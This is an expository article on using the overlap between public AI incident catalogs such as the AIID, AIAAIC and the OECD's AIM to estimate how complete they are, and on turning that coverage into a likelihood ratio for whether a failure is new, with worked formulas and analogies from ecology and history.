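# Estimating how complete AI failure catalogs are from the overlap between them

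## Failure catalogs and the two-list estimate

Public catalogs of AI failures collect reports of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match or a scam call in a cloned voice. Researchers, regulators and product teams search them to learn what has gone wrong before. The catalogs are incomplete, as the people who run them acknowledge. It is hard to tell how much they miss because nobody has a full list of AI failures to check them against.

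Capture-recapture methods are statistical methods that estimate the size of a population nobody can count in full. Biologists developed them for fish and birds, and epidemiologists later adapted them to lists of patients. The simplest version needs only two incomplete lists of the same kind of thing. The less the lists overlap, the more is probably missing from both. For a failure catalog, the method estimates coverage, the share of all relevant failures that the catalog contains. Coverage matters to anyone who searches a catalog for a failure, doesn't find it and wants to conclude that it is new.

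### The main catalogs

A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modeled it on commercial aviation's accident records and the numbered public list of software vulnerabilities. It covers alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone can submit a link, usually to a news article, and human editors decide what becomes an entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put the AIID at 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, built from 5,866 submissions by 123 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones. The work is far more concentrated than the number of contributors suggests, since the AIID's *About* page lists 902 new incidents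 under the name of its lead editor, Daniel Atherton. By mid-November 2026 the AIID had reached Incident 1828, though that number is an identifier and not a count.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, has a wider remit because it includes controversies, such as Adobe's training of an image generator on competitors' images, which may not qualify as incidents under a stricter definition. It too accepts reports from anyone and reviews them before publication. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) counted 905 AIAAIC entries in May 2024, when the AIID had 657. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the two catalogs' records as of September 2026 and found 2,872 separate incidents since 2016.

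The largest catalog by far is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly high-income countries. Software builds it, with no public submissions so far. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news platform processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Incidents are events that have led to harm, and hazards are events that plausibly could. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM as of spring 2026. By early December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined. The hazards vary widely, and one December entry consists of Elon Musk warning in interviews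 that AI could drive humanity extinct.

Two similar resources serve different purposes. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) aims to list the ways models, datasets and systems can fail, rather than specific occasions when they failed. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to sort AIID reports under five classification schemes. Because the tracker takes its incidents from the AIID, comparing the two would not help estimate what both have missed.

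### Incidents, failure modes and coverage

An incident is one event, but identifying one takes some editorial judgment, because the catalogs start from documents and many documents can concern the same event. The AIID groups those documents under a single number. McGregor gives the example of Incident 3, which contained 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, so one incident covered more than one crash. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries by AIID editors, concludes that some patterns of incidents are structurally ambiguous and that uncertainty in reporting is unavoidable.

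A failure mode is a kind of failure, which may recur in any number of incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), published in August, lists new AIID entries that include two collisions from the same week in March. A Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass, and two days later a delivery robot from another company, Coco, also crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. These are two incidents, but whether they are one failure mode depends on how finely someone draws the categories. "Delivery robot hits street furniture" covers both, but only the first entry's title mentions undetected glass. People who ask whether a failure has happened before usually mean the failure mode, whereas the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM count incidents.

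A catalog's size is also a poor guide to its coverage. According to the same roundup, the AIID added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and more than a dozen of them concerned Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and went back through the local press to collect earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. As Atherton points out, the cluster partly reflects what the editor researched in those months, so it doesn't measure how often such harms occur. The search no doubt improved the AIID's coverage of Kosovo, but its effect on worldwide coverage is unknown, because coverage is the share of all AI failures that the catalog records. If failures grew at a faster rate than the catalog, its coverage fell even as the editors added entries.

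Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public catalog as a series of six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must recognize it as an AI failure. A record has to exist and survive. That record must reach a person who reports it, the catalog must pick up the report, and the report must fit the catalog's definition. The losses multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 percent of failures pass each of the first five filters. Only about 17 percent then reach the catalog's editors, although no single filter looks severe. (A report that falls outside the definition is a different matter, since the catalog never set out to include it.)

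The denominator of a coverage estimate is the target population, meaning all the failures, recorded or not, that the estimate is about. An estimate means little until its author specifies this population, because the choice can greatly change the result. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in 2024 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in a US user who had sought support, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching incidents, both suicides. From OpenAI's published figures and other public data, they then estimated that about 2.4 million conversations that year fitted the description. The AIID's coverage is around one in a million if the target population includes all of these conversations, but it must be much higher if the population includes only those that preceded a death.

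### From overlap to an estimate

Suppose, using invented figures, that two catalogs cover the same kind of failure over the same period. The first has 300 entries, the second has 200, and 60 failures appear in both. The first catalog therefore contains 30 percent of the failures in the second. If it was as likely to contain those failures as any others, it contains about 30 percent of all failures. It has 300 entries, so the target population is about 1,000 failures.

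In symbols, let n1 and n2 be the sizes of the two lists, m the number of failures they share, and N the unknown size of the target population. The argument sets the first list's share of the whole population equal to its share of the second list:

n1 / N = m / n2

Rearranging gives the two-list estimate, which statisticians know as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N = n1 × n2 / m = 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

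The coverage of the first list is m / n2, here 30 percent, and the coverage of the second is m / n1, here 20 percent. Together the lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different failures, where subtracting 60 avoids counting the shared ones twice. Their joint coverage, the share of the target population found in at least one list, is therefore 440 / 1,000, or 44 percent. The remaining 560 failures are in neither. The miss rates give the same result, since the first list misses 70 percent of failures and the second misses 80 percent of those, which leaves 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent in neither list.

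| | In second list | Not in second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In first list | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not in first list | 140 | 560 (estimated) | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Comparing the lists shows that 60 failures appear in both, 240 only in the first and 140 only in the second. The estimate fills the remaining cell, the number of failures in neither list, with 240 × 140 / 60 = 560.

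We can infer very little about completeness from the list sizes alone. If the lists of 300 and 200 failures share 120, the estimated population is 500, and together they cover 76 percent of it. If they share only 30, the estimate rises to 2,000 and joint coverage falls below 24 percent.

The coverage of the first list is m / n2, which can be calculated without knowing that list's size. A researcher can therefore estimate how complete a catalog is by taking a list of failures from elsewhere, looking up each one in the catalog and noting the share that appears there. This helps with AIM, which offers no bulk download and, as Mengesha and colleagues found, returns at most 100 results at a time.

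### Small overlaps and the margin of error

The simple ratio behaves badly when the overlap is small. One shared record more or less then moves the result a long way, and with no shared records the formula divides by zero. On average it also comes out too high. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction that deals with the division by zero and removes most of the bias:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

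For the lists of 300 and 200, Chapman's formula gives 301 × 201 / 61 − 1, or about 991, a negligible difference from the simple formula's 1,000. For lists a tenth of the size, with 30 and 20 entries and 6 shared, the simple formula gives 100 and Chapman's gives 92. Chapman found that the corrected estimate can be far too low when the expected overlap, n1 × n2 / N, is very small.

Either figure needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of which failures happened to enter which list. A good one for this purpose, which the statistician Mauricio Sadinle examined in 2009, treats the recorded failures as certain and applies the uncertainty only to the missing ones. It begins with a slightly adjusted estimate of the number missing:

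U = (n1 − m + 0.5) × (n2 − m + 0.5) / (m + 0.5)

The spread s comes from the same counts:

s² = 1/(m + 0.5) + 1/(n1 − m + 0.5) + 1/(n2 − m + 0.5) + (m + 0.5) / [(n1 − m + 0.5) × (n2 − m + 0.5)]

The 95 percent interval then runs from n1 + n2 − m − 0.5 + U / k to n1 + n2 − m − 0.5 + U × k, where k is e raised to the power 1.96 × s.

In the worked example, U is about 559, s is about 0.17 and k is about 1.40. The number of missing failures could plausibly be as low as about 400 or as high as about 780, which puts the target population between 838 and 1,222 and joint coverage between 36 and 53 percent. The population interval extends further above 1,000 than below it, as it should, because the population can't be smaller than the 440 failures already recorded but has no fixed upper limit.

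For the lists of 30 and 20 with 6 shared records, the interval for the total runs from 63 to 198, so joint coverage could be anywhere from 22 to 70 percent. A comparison with only a handful of matches can show that the catalogs are missing failures, but it can't give a precise estimate of how many.

These intervals account only for chance. If the lists don't meet the formula's assumptions, a very large overlap will produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

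### What the estimate assumes

The two-list estimate rests on four assumptions.

- Fixed population: both lists draw on the same target population, and no failures enter or leave it between the compiling of one list and the other.
- Correct matching: whoever compares the lists recognizes every shared failure and never pairs two different ones.
- Independent lists: a failure's presence in one list does not change its chance of entering the other.
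- Equal capture in at least one list: in one of the two lists, every failure in the target population has the same capture probability, meaning the same chance of getting in.

The estimate works if just one of the lists is equally likely to include every failure. Suppose the first list has a 30 percent chance of including each failure, while the second strongly favors dramatic ones. The first list will still contain about 30 percent of the failures in the second, as it would of any other selection, so m / n2 remains a sound estimate of the first list's coverage. But if both lists favor the same failures, their overlap makes each look more complete than it is.

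The AI catalogs may not be independent of one another. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both the AIID and AIAAIC as drawing primarily on news and trade media, and Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AIID and AIM share many sources. A failure that no journalist wrote about is unlikely to appear in any of the three. Catalogs also contribute incidents directly to one another. Agarwal and Nene's table of the most active AIID contributors lists AIAAIC with 25 incidents, about 4 percent of the total at the time.

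Two lists alone are not enough to test whether they are independent. Comparing them yields three counts, and the model has three unknowns: the size of the population and the capture probability in each list. The model can therefore fit any three counts exactly, even when the lists are dependent. Evidence about dependence has to come from elsewhere, such as a third list or knowledge of how the compilers worked.

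### From marked fish to patient registers

The Danish fisheries biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen introduced the marking of animals for this purpose in the 1890s, while studying young plaice migrating into the Limfjord, a sound in northern Denmark. The principle is the same as with two lists. A biologist marks and releases a first catch of fish, and the share of marked fish in a later catch indicates what share of the whole population the first catch had taken. Frederick Lincoln of the US Department of Agriculture published a version for ducks in 1930, using the leg bands that hunters sent back. If hunters return the bands of, say, 12 percent of the banded ducks in a season, they have presumably shot about 12 percent of all ducks, and the season's total kill divided by 0.12 gives the population. Lincoln's second sample was a by-product of hunting rather than a designed survey, much as news-based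 catalogs are a by-product of reporting.

In 1949, C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming extended the method from animals to records, using it to check the registration of births and deaths in an area near Calcutta. They compared the registrar's list with one that interviewers had compiled by going from house to house. A match between the lists took the place of the mark on an animal, so someone had to decide whether two entries referred to the same person. Sekar and Deming also saw that the registrar and the interviewers might miss the same sort of people. To address this, they divided the population into more uniform groups, made a separate estimate for each and added up the results.

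Epidemiologists began using the method in the late 1960s to estimate how many cases a disease register had missed, typically by comparing hospital records with a second source. In 1993 McCarty and colleagues recommended it in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* for correcting disease rates for undercounting. Later researchers extended it to groups that no register covers well, such as people who inject drugs. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate form to deaths at sea.

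No capture-recapture estimate for the AI catalogs appears to have been published as of December 2026. Mengesha and colleagues come close, borrowing their general approach from epidemiology and citing the 1993 paper, but they use the AIID and AIM only to set a lower bound on harm and rely on surveys and company data for the rest. Allmendinger and colleagues did much of the necessary work in order to compare AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. They combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, merged duplicates, and had 9,001 incidents. That total corresponds to the 440 in the worked example. Estimating how many incidents the catalogs missed would also require the number that two of them each recorded separately, which corresponds to the 60.

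## From an empty search to a likelihood ratio for novelty

Suppose a product team sees its AI system fail in a way nobody on the team recognizes. A reviewer searches the catalogs and finds nothing similar, so the team wants to call the failure new. The strength of that conclusion depends on how likely the reviewer was to find an earlier case if one existed, and that probability depends mostly on the catalogs' coverage.

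A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an empty search supports the hypothesis that a failure is new. It is the probability of an empty search if the failure is new, divided by the probability of an empty search if the failure has happened before. A ratio of 1 means the search is no evidence either way, while a ratio of 10 means an empty search is ten times as probable for a new failure as for an old one.

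### Deriving the ratio

If the failure is new, the catalogs can't contain an earlier case, so the search should come up empty unless the reviewer mistakes another entry for a match. If the chance of such a false match is f, the search is empty with probability 1 − f.

If the failure has happened before, two things must go right for the reviewer to find it. At least one of the catalogs must contain it, which has probability c, the joint coverage. The reviewer must also find the entry and recognize it, which has probability s, the search sensitivity. Both happen with probability c × s, so the search is empty with probability 1 − c × s. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio for novelty:

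ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − c × s)

False matches usually matter little. If a reviewer makes a false match in 5 percent of searches, the ratio falls by only 5 percent. A false match can also occur in a search that would otherwise be empty when the failure has happened before. If that is equally common, f cancels out, and the formula slightly understates the ratio. The table sets f to zero.

| Joint coverage (c) | Ratio if the reviewer never misses an entry (s = 1) | Ratio if the reviewer finds 70 percent of entries (s = 0.7) |
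|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| 44% | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| 60% | 2.50 | 1.72 |
| 70% | 3.33 | 1.96 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 2.27 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 2.70 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 2.99 |

Catalogs that contain half of all failures give a ratio of only 2. The ratio rises fastest near full coverage, doubling between 90 and 95 percent. But those gains require a very good search. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the ratio can't exceed 3.3 even if the catalogs contain every failure.

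### From the ratio to a probability

To get from the ratio to the probability that the failure is new, the team also needs a prior probability, meaning how likely it thought novelty was before anyone searched. The odds of novelty after the search are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

In the worked example of two lists, joint coverage was 44 percent, so the ratio is about 1.8 with a perfect search. If half of 1,000 unfamiliar failures are new, the search finds nothing for all 500 new ones and for 280, or 56 percent, of the 500 old ones. Of the 780 empty searches, 500 concern new failures, so an empty search raises the probability of novelty from 50 to 64 percent.

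Now suppose that only 10 percent of unfamiliar failures are new, perhaps because the team hasn't been following the field. The search finds nothing for all 100 new failures and for 504 of the 900 old ones, so an empty search raises the probability of novelty from 10 to only 17 percent. The failure has probably happened before, even though the reviewer didn't find it. With a search sensitivity of 0.7, the probabilities of novelty in the two cases fall to 59 and 14 percent.

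A team that starts out 50 percent sure that a failure is new needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to become 95 percent sure, so c × s must be nearly 95 percent. A team that starts out 10 percent sure needs a ratio of 171, which requires a search that would find more than 99 percent of earlier cases.

### When coverage is uncertain

The value of c is an estimate with a margin of error. For a single search, the formula uses only the mean of c, because the chance of an empty search falls linearly as coverage rises.

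Suppose coverage is equally likely to be 20 or 68 percent. The catalogs then miss either 80 or 32 percent of failures, an average of 56 percent, so the ratio is 1 / 0.56, or 1.79. The team would get the same ratio if it knew coverage was exactly 44 percent. Averaging the ratios for the two possibilities, 1.25 and 3.13, would give 2.19, which overstates the evidence.

Coverage also has to be averaged over the possible population sizes, not calculated from the mean population size. Suppose 440 recorded failures come from a population that is equally likely to number 600 or 1,400. Coverage is then either 73 or 31 percent, with a mean of 52 percent, and the correct ratio is 2.1. Dividing 440 by the mean population of 1,000 would give coverage of only 44 percent. The difference is small when the interval for population size is narrow, but it can be substantial when the catalogs share only a handful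 of records.

The width of the interval does matter when a team searches for many failures, because all the results depend on the same c. If the estimate of c is too high, every result looks stronger than it is.

### Arguments from silence

Historians have long debated this kind of inference, known as an argument from silence, which concludes that something didn't happen because a source that might have mentioned it doesn't. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* presents the philosopher Timothy McGrew's analysis, which breaks the argument into three questions. If the event had happened, how likely is it that the author would have noticed it? If the author had noticed it, how likely is it that they would have recorded it? If they had recorded it, how likely is it that the record would have survived and that historians would know of it?

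The product of the three probabilities plays the same role as c × s. If each is 90 percent, the product is 73 percent, and an author's silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50 to 79 percent. If each is 67 percent, silence raises it only to about 59 percent. Silence can therefore be very weak evidence even when the author would probably have noticed the event and would probably have written it down.

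Milstead extends the analysis to cases where we know of a writer's silence only through another writer. The Victorian writer Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John, because a later church historian, Eusebius, doesn't mention Papias referring to them. For us to learn that Papias knew them, two writers would have to notice and record the fact, and both records would have to survive, so there are six probabilities to multiply. At 95 percent each, the argument is about as strong as McGrew's with three probabilities at 90 percent. At 60 percent each, it barely moves the probability from 50 percent.

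News-based catalogs of AI failures are also second-hand sources. A journalist has to learn of a failure and report it, and then an editor or contributor has to find the report and enter it. In the earlier illustration of the filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe, 17 percent of failures reached the editors. Even if the editors accepted all of those and the reviewer never missed an entry, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise a 50 percent probability of novelty to 55 percent.

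The inference is still not a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that some versions of it are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The philosopher Elliott Sober reached a similar result by comparing likelihoods, using fossils as one example. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must once have lived, so failing to find an intermediate fossil is evidence against common ancestry. The evidence is very weak, however, because so few organisms leave a fossil that anyone finds.

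*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes six phases in the life of a type of AI incident, beginning with "No Evidenced Occurrence", and gives the stricter advice to treat that phase as absence of evidence rather than evidence of absence. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the ratio is above 1 whenever c × s is larger than f, and an empty search is then some evidence of absence. The advice is still sensible for a regulator looking at a blank column in a database, because that evidence may be weak enough to ignore.

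According to Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, such an inference is reliable when, for a high proportion of the claims in question, a person relying on the source has evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. In the formula, this means c × s must be close to 1 and f close to 0.

### How often a search finds what is there

Search sensitivity is easier to measure than coverage, because a tester can search for entries known to exist. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, did something close to this with an October 2024 copy of the AIID, which held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports about them. They took 475 reports, hid which incident each belonged to, and had several programs rank all the incidents by similarity to each report.

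A standard keyword method, which scores shared words, put the right incident among its top ten results for 67 percent of the reports. The best program converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an embedding) and compared the lists. It reached 99 percent after training on other AIID reports, but 86 percent when it had only the titles. At 44 percent coverage, an empty search gives a likelihood ratio of 1.42 with the keyword method and 1.77 with the best program.

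The 99 percent figure is probably too high for a reviewer checking novelty. Russo and colleagues matched reports to the event they described, and two articles about one event tend to share names, places and dates. An earlier case of the same failure mode may share none of these with the candidate. Many of the test reports probably also concerned incidents whose other coverage was in the program's training data. Even when the right entry is among the ten results, a person still has to recognize it.

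Recognition depends on what counts as the same failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar harms but with different causes. In one the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other it misidentified a stop sign. A reviewer who compares only vehicles and injuries would falsely match them and dismiss a new failure as an old one. A reviewer who requires identical causes will reject some genuine matches, especially when the news reports don't give the cause, which lowers sensitivity.

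A team can measure its own s by having someone write short descriptions of failures already in the catalogs, without copying the catalogs' wording, and counting how many the reviewer finds. This also works for failure modes, as long as the team decides beforehand which entries count as a match.

### Three meanings of "new"

A failure missing from the catalogs may never have happened before, may have happened without anyone documenting it, or may be documented somewhere the catalogs don't cover, such as a court file, a local newspaper or a company's own records. People use "new" or "novel" for all three cases, and the evidence they need depends on which cases they want to rule out.

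If the claim is only that the failure is missing from these catalogs, coverage is 100 percent by definition, because the target population is the catalogs' own entries. The only risk is that the reviewer overlooked a matching entry. With no false matches, the likelihood ratio is 1 / (1 − s), where s is the sensitivity of the search. This is about 3 for a sensitivity of 67 percent and 100 for a sensitivity of 99 percent. Catalog overlap has no bearing on this claim, which is still useful to an editor deciding whether a submission needs a new entry.

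A researcher who says that nobody has documented the failure before is making a larger claim, one whose target population is every failure documented anywhere. Overlap can help with the publicly reported failures. But a failure recorded only in a developer's private database cannot enter either list, so it affects neither the lists' sizes nor their overlap, and the estimate leaves it out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the AIID, AVID and AIM contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. At best, overlap between public catalogs measures their coverage of the public record.

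For the claim that the failure has never happened, the target population must include all past failures, even those nobody recorded or noticed. Overlap alone can only set an upper limit on coverage of that population, because adding undocumented failures lowers coverage. If the catalogs contain 44 percent of publicly documented failures, and half of all failures are publicly documented, joint coverage is 22 percent and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.79 to 1.28. The share of failures that become public has to be estimated from other evidence, such as surveys or company data.

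That share can be tiny. The AIID contains around one in a million of the chatbot conversations about self-harm, so the absence of any one conversation is worthless as evidence that it never took place. However, a reviewer can find a failure mode with many past incidents as long as one of them is on record.

### Coverage of failures like the candidate

A ratio based on average coverage can be badly wrong for a particular failure. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 failures in the worked example made national news, and that the catalogs contain 380 of those but only 60 of the other 600. Average coverage is still 44 percent, which gives a ratio of 1.8 for an empty search. But for a failure that would have made national news, coverage is 95 percent and the ratio is 20. For any other failure, coverage is 10 percent and the ratio is 1.1.

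So c has to be the coverage of failures that resemble the candidate in whatever affects their chance of getting into a catalog. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and organizations, and Abraham and colleagues find that the AIID underrepresents minor events. A scheduling error at a Portuguese hospital and a fatal crash involving a Tesla in California therefore need very different values of c, even if the same kind of software fault caused both.

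The earlier failures that the reviewer is looking for may have been less dramatic than the candidate. A fault that has now caused a death may already have caused a dozen near misses that no journalist heard about, so a team investigating the death can't assume that the press would have covered any earlier case. To judge whether the failure mode is new, the team also needs to know how completely the catalogs cover near misses.

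The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied the everyday version of this reasoning, in which someone rejects a rumor because they think they would have heard by now if it were true. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* lists Goldberg's conditions for such a belief to count as knowledge. Some source must reliably report on such matters and have had enough time to report this one, and the person must be in a position to come across its reports but not have seen one about it.

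The paper then describes a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit who hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers without good reason. The worker dismisses this, reasoning that the local newspaper would have reported it. The same inference would be sound for a baseball team moving to another state, which newspapers reliably cover, but it fails for police mistreatment because, in the paper's example, racial injustice keeps such reports from reaching the worker.

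A researcher can estimate c for a narrower class by comparing only the entries that belong to it, as Sekar and Deming did for different groups of births and deaths. But narrow classes have small overlaps, so their estimates have wide intervals. The researcher therefore has to choose between a precise estimate for failures in general and a rough one for failures like the candidate. The rough one is usually better for judging novelty, because the formula uses only the estimate's mean.

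Reporting delays need separate attention because catalogs fill up slowly. Mengesha and colleagues observe that news articles about an incident often appear days, months or years after it. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for driverless car incidents in the AIID, but a median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very late reports can greatly raise a mean. Still, finding no recent incidents is clearly less informative for some types of failure than for others.

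This affects new technology most. If a failure became possible only when a product launched six months ago, every earlier case must also be less than six months old. Suppose the catalogs will eventually contain 44 percent of those cases but have only 60 percent of those entries so far. Joint coverage is then about 26 percent and the ratio is 1.36. The team could search again a year later for cases that preceded its own, and an empty result would then be stronger evidence of novelty.

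### How ecologists decide that a species is absent

Ecologists face the same problem when they search a site for an animal and don't find it. Kery (2002), in *Inferring the absence of a species*, used 645 visits to 87 sites to work out how often an observer would detect three European snake species where they were known to live. Detection depended heavily on population size. A single visit had a 23 percent chance of revealing a small population of asp vipers and a 70 percent chance of revealing a large one. For smooth snakes, the figures were 9 and 56 percent.

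When the number of snakes at a site is unknown, Kery recommends the cautious assumption that any population is small. An observer then needs 12 empty visits to conclude that asp vipers are absent, 26 for grass snakes and 34 for smooth snakes. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know how much attention earlier cases would have attracted could use the catalogs' coverage of obscure failures.

The 12 visits come from multiplying miss rates. If each visit misses a small viper population 77 percent of the time, 12 visits in a row will miss it about 4 percent of the time. Concluding that the site has only a 4 percent chance of containing vipers would confuse the probability of finding nothing if the species is present with the probability that the species is present if nobody finds it. Wintle, Walshe and colleagues call this mistake the inverse fallacy in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting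 non-detection when observations are imperfect*.

Their formula adds the missing prior. Let p be the chance that one survey detects the species if it is present, n the number of empty surveys and Ψ the probability, before the surveys, that the species is there. The probability that it is there after all is:

Ψ(1 − p)ⁿ / [Ψ(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − Ψ)]

If each survey has a 50 percent chance of detecting a species that is present, six surveys will all miss it 1.6 percent of the time. If one in four similar sites contains the species, the chance that it is present after six empty surveys is 0.5 percent. If three in four do, the chance is 4.5 percent, about nine times as high. Wintle and colleagues prefer to base the prior on earlier surveys rather than on judgment. A team could estimate its own prior in a similar way, by checking how many of the failures it once called new turned out, after a thorough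 investigation, to have precedents.

A better search method also reduces the number of surveys needed to conclude that a species is absent. For an Australian tree frog, searching streams at night had a 56 percent chance of detecting the species, compared with 35 percent for automatic sound recording. At the streams where the frogs were most likely to live, it took about nine empty searches or 18 empty recordings to be 95 percent sure they were absent.

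The ecologists' formula contains the same likelihood ratio that applies to a search for an AI failure. After n empty surveys, the ratio in favor of absence is 1 / (1 − p)ⁿ. For one survey with p = c × s, it becomes 1 / (1 − c × s). Searching two independent catalogs is like making two surveys with different detection rates. In the worked example, the catalogs miss 70 and 80 percent of failures, so the ratio is 1 / (0.7 × 0.8), which is again 1.79.

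Searching more catalogs would help, but it would take many of them. Wintle and colleagues calculate that with a 30 percent chance of detection, which matches the coverage of the first list, it takes 13 empty surveys to go from even odds to 99 percent confidence that a species is absent. If the prior chance that it is present is only 10 percent, it takes seven. Both figures assume that the surveys are independent, and catalogs that draw on the same news stories may be far from independent. If every entry in the second list also appears in the first, searching both gives a ratio of 1.43, the same as searching the first alone.

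## Four AI incident catalogs: matching records and aligning definitions

In the worked example, the two catalogs share 60 failures. With real catalogs, someone has to find the number of shared failures by comparing entries and deciding which ones describe the same event. A study that merged four catalogs in January 2024 involved most of this work but did not produce the figures needed for an estimate.

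### Why a merged list is not enough

For *SoK*, May, Krüger and Leich (2024) searched four catalogs for incidents that threatened safety or security. They downloaded 2,397 entries: 1,294 from AIAAIC, 632 from the AIID, 423 from Where in the World is AI?, which lists incidents by location, and 48 from AVID. They kept the 648 entries that had working sources and described an actual event between 2014 and 2023 that posed a risk to safety or security. Removing duplicates left 442, and a closer reading reduced these to 240, of which 183 came from AIAAIC and 27 from the AIID.

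A two-list estimate needs the sizes of two particular catalogs and the overlap between them. The 206 deleted duplicates don't give that overlap, because May and colleagues don't report which catalogs the duplicates came from. They also don't report how the 648 entries were divided among the four catalogs. The number of duplicates can also differ from the number of shared events, because an event in all four catalogs would account for three duplicates, and an event that one catalog listed twice would account for one.

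The missing details could change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the 648 entries were split in the same proportions as the original downloads, with about 350 from AIAAIC, 171 from the AIID and 127 from the other two, and that no catalog listed the same failure twice. AIAAIC and the AIID would then share between 79 and 171 failures, because with fewer than 79, those two alone would contain more than the 442 distinct failures in the merged list. With 79 shared failures, the estimated population is 350 × 171 / 79, or about 758. With 171, it is 350, which is impossible because it is less than 442.

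The dataset that May and colleagues published doesn't show how much the catalogs overlap, because they deleted the duplicates. By their description, it contains only the 240 final entries, each with an identifier from a single catalog.

Someone could still recover part of it by looking up the 183 AIAAIC incidents in a copy of the AIID from the same date. The share found there would be an estimate of the AIID's coverage of safety and security incidents. This works only if May and colleagues always kept the AIAAIC version of a shared incident. If they sometimes kept the AIID's version, some shared incidents would be missing from the 183 and the estimate would be too low. Looking up the other 57 entries in AIAAIC would reveal any such cases.

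### Incidents, issues and hazards

After removing duplicates, May and colleagues discarded 202 of the 442 entries as irrelevant. An overlap counted before that step would have included many failures outside the target population. The problem is worse when the catalogs use different inclusion criteria.

The AIID separates incidents from issues, which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines as alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. One of its examples is a report that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning software. The report counts as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

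AIM's nearest equivalent to an issue is a hazard, but the two catalogs treat near misses differently. The AIID lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as Incident 8, but a near miss like that would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. A researcher who compares the AIID only with AIM's incidents will find no match for many near misses. Including AIM's hazards recovers those matches but also adds general warnings that the AIID would not count as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the AIID editors' plan to harmonize issues with hazards. Until then, a researcher would have to sort the hazards by hand.

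AIAAIC's total can also be misleading because it combines incidents and issues. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the catalog held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. This combination probably explains why Agarwal and Nene counted only 905 entries in May 2024, four months after May and colleagues had downloaded 1,294.

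If none of the issues matches an AIID incident, including them increases the size of AIAAIC but not the overlap. Using a size of 1,420 instead of 1,009 then raises the estimated population by 41 percent, whatever the overlap is.

Looking up the AIID's incidents in AIAAIC avoids this problem because the calculation doesn't use AIAAIC's size. The reverse lookup would make the AIID seem incomplete for leaving out controversies that are outside its scope.

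### One event in several entries, or several in one

AIM adds new articles to an event for four days. According to the OECD, later articles are likely to become a separate event. Software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and a language model decides whether to merge them, but many duplicates evidently remain. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for cases of US chatbot users and self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general pattern rather than one event, three individual cases remained. For 2024, the same process left one case from eight entries.

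Duplicates can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the 200 failures in the second list of the worked example take up 300 entries. If the researcher uses 300 as the size of the list but matches each shared failure only once, the overlap stays at 60 and the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

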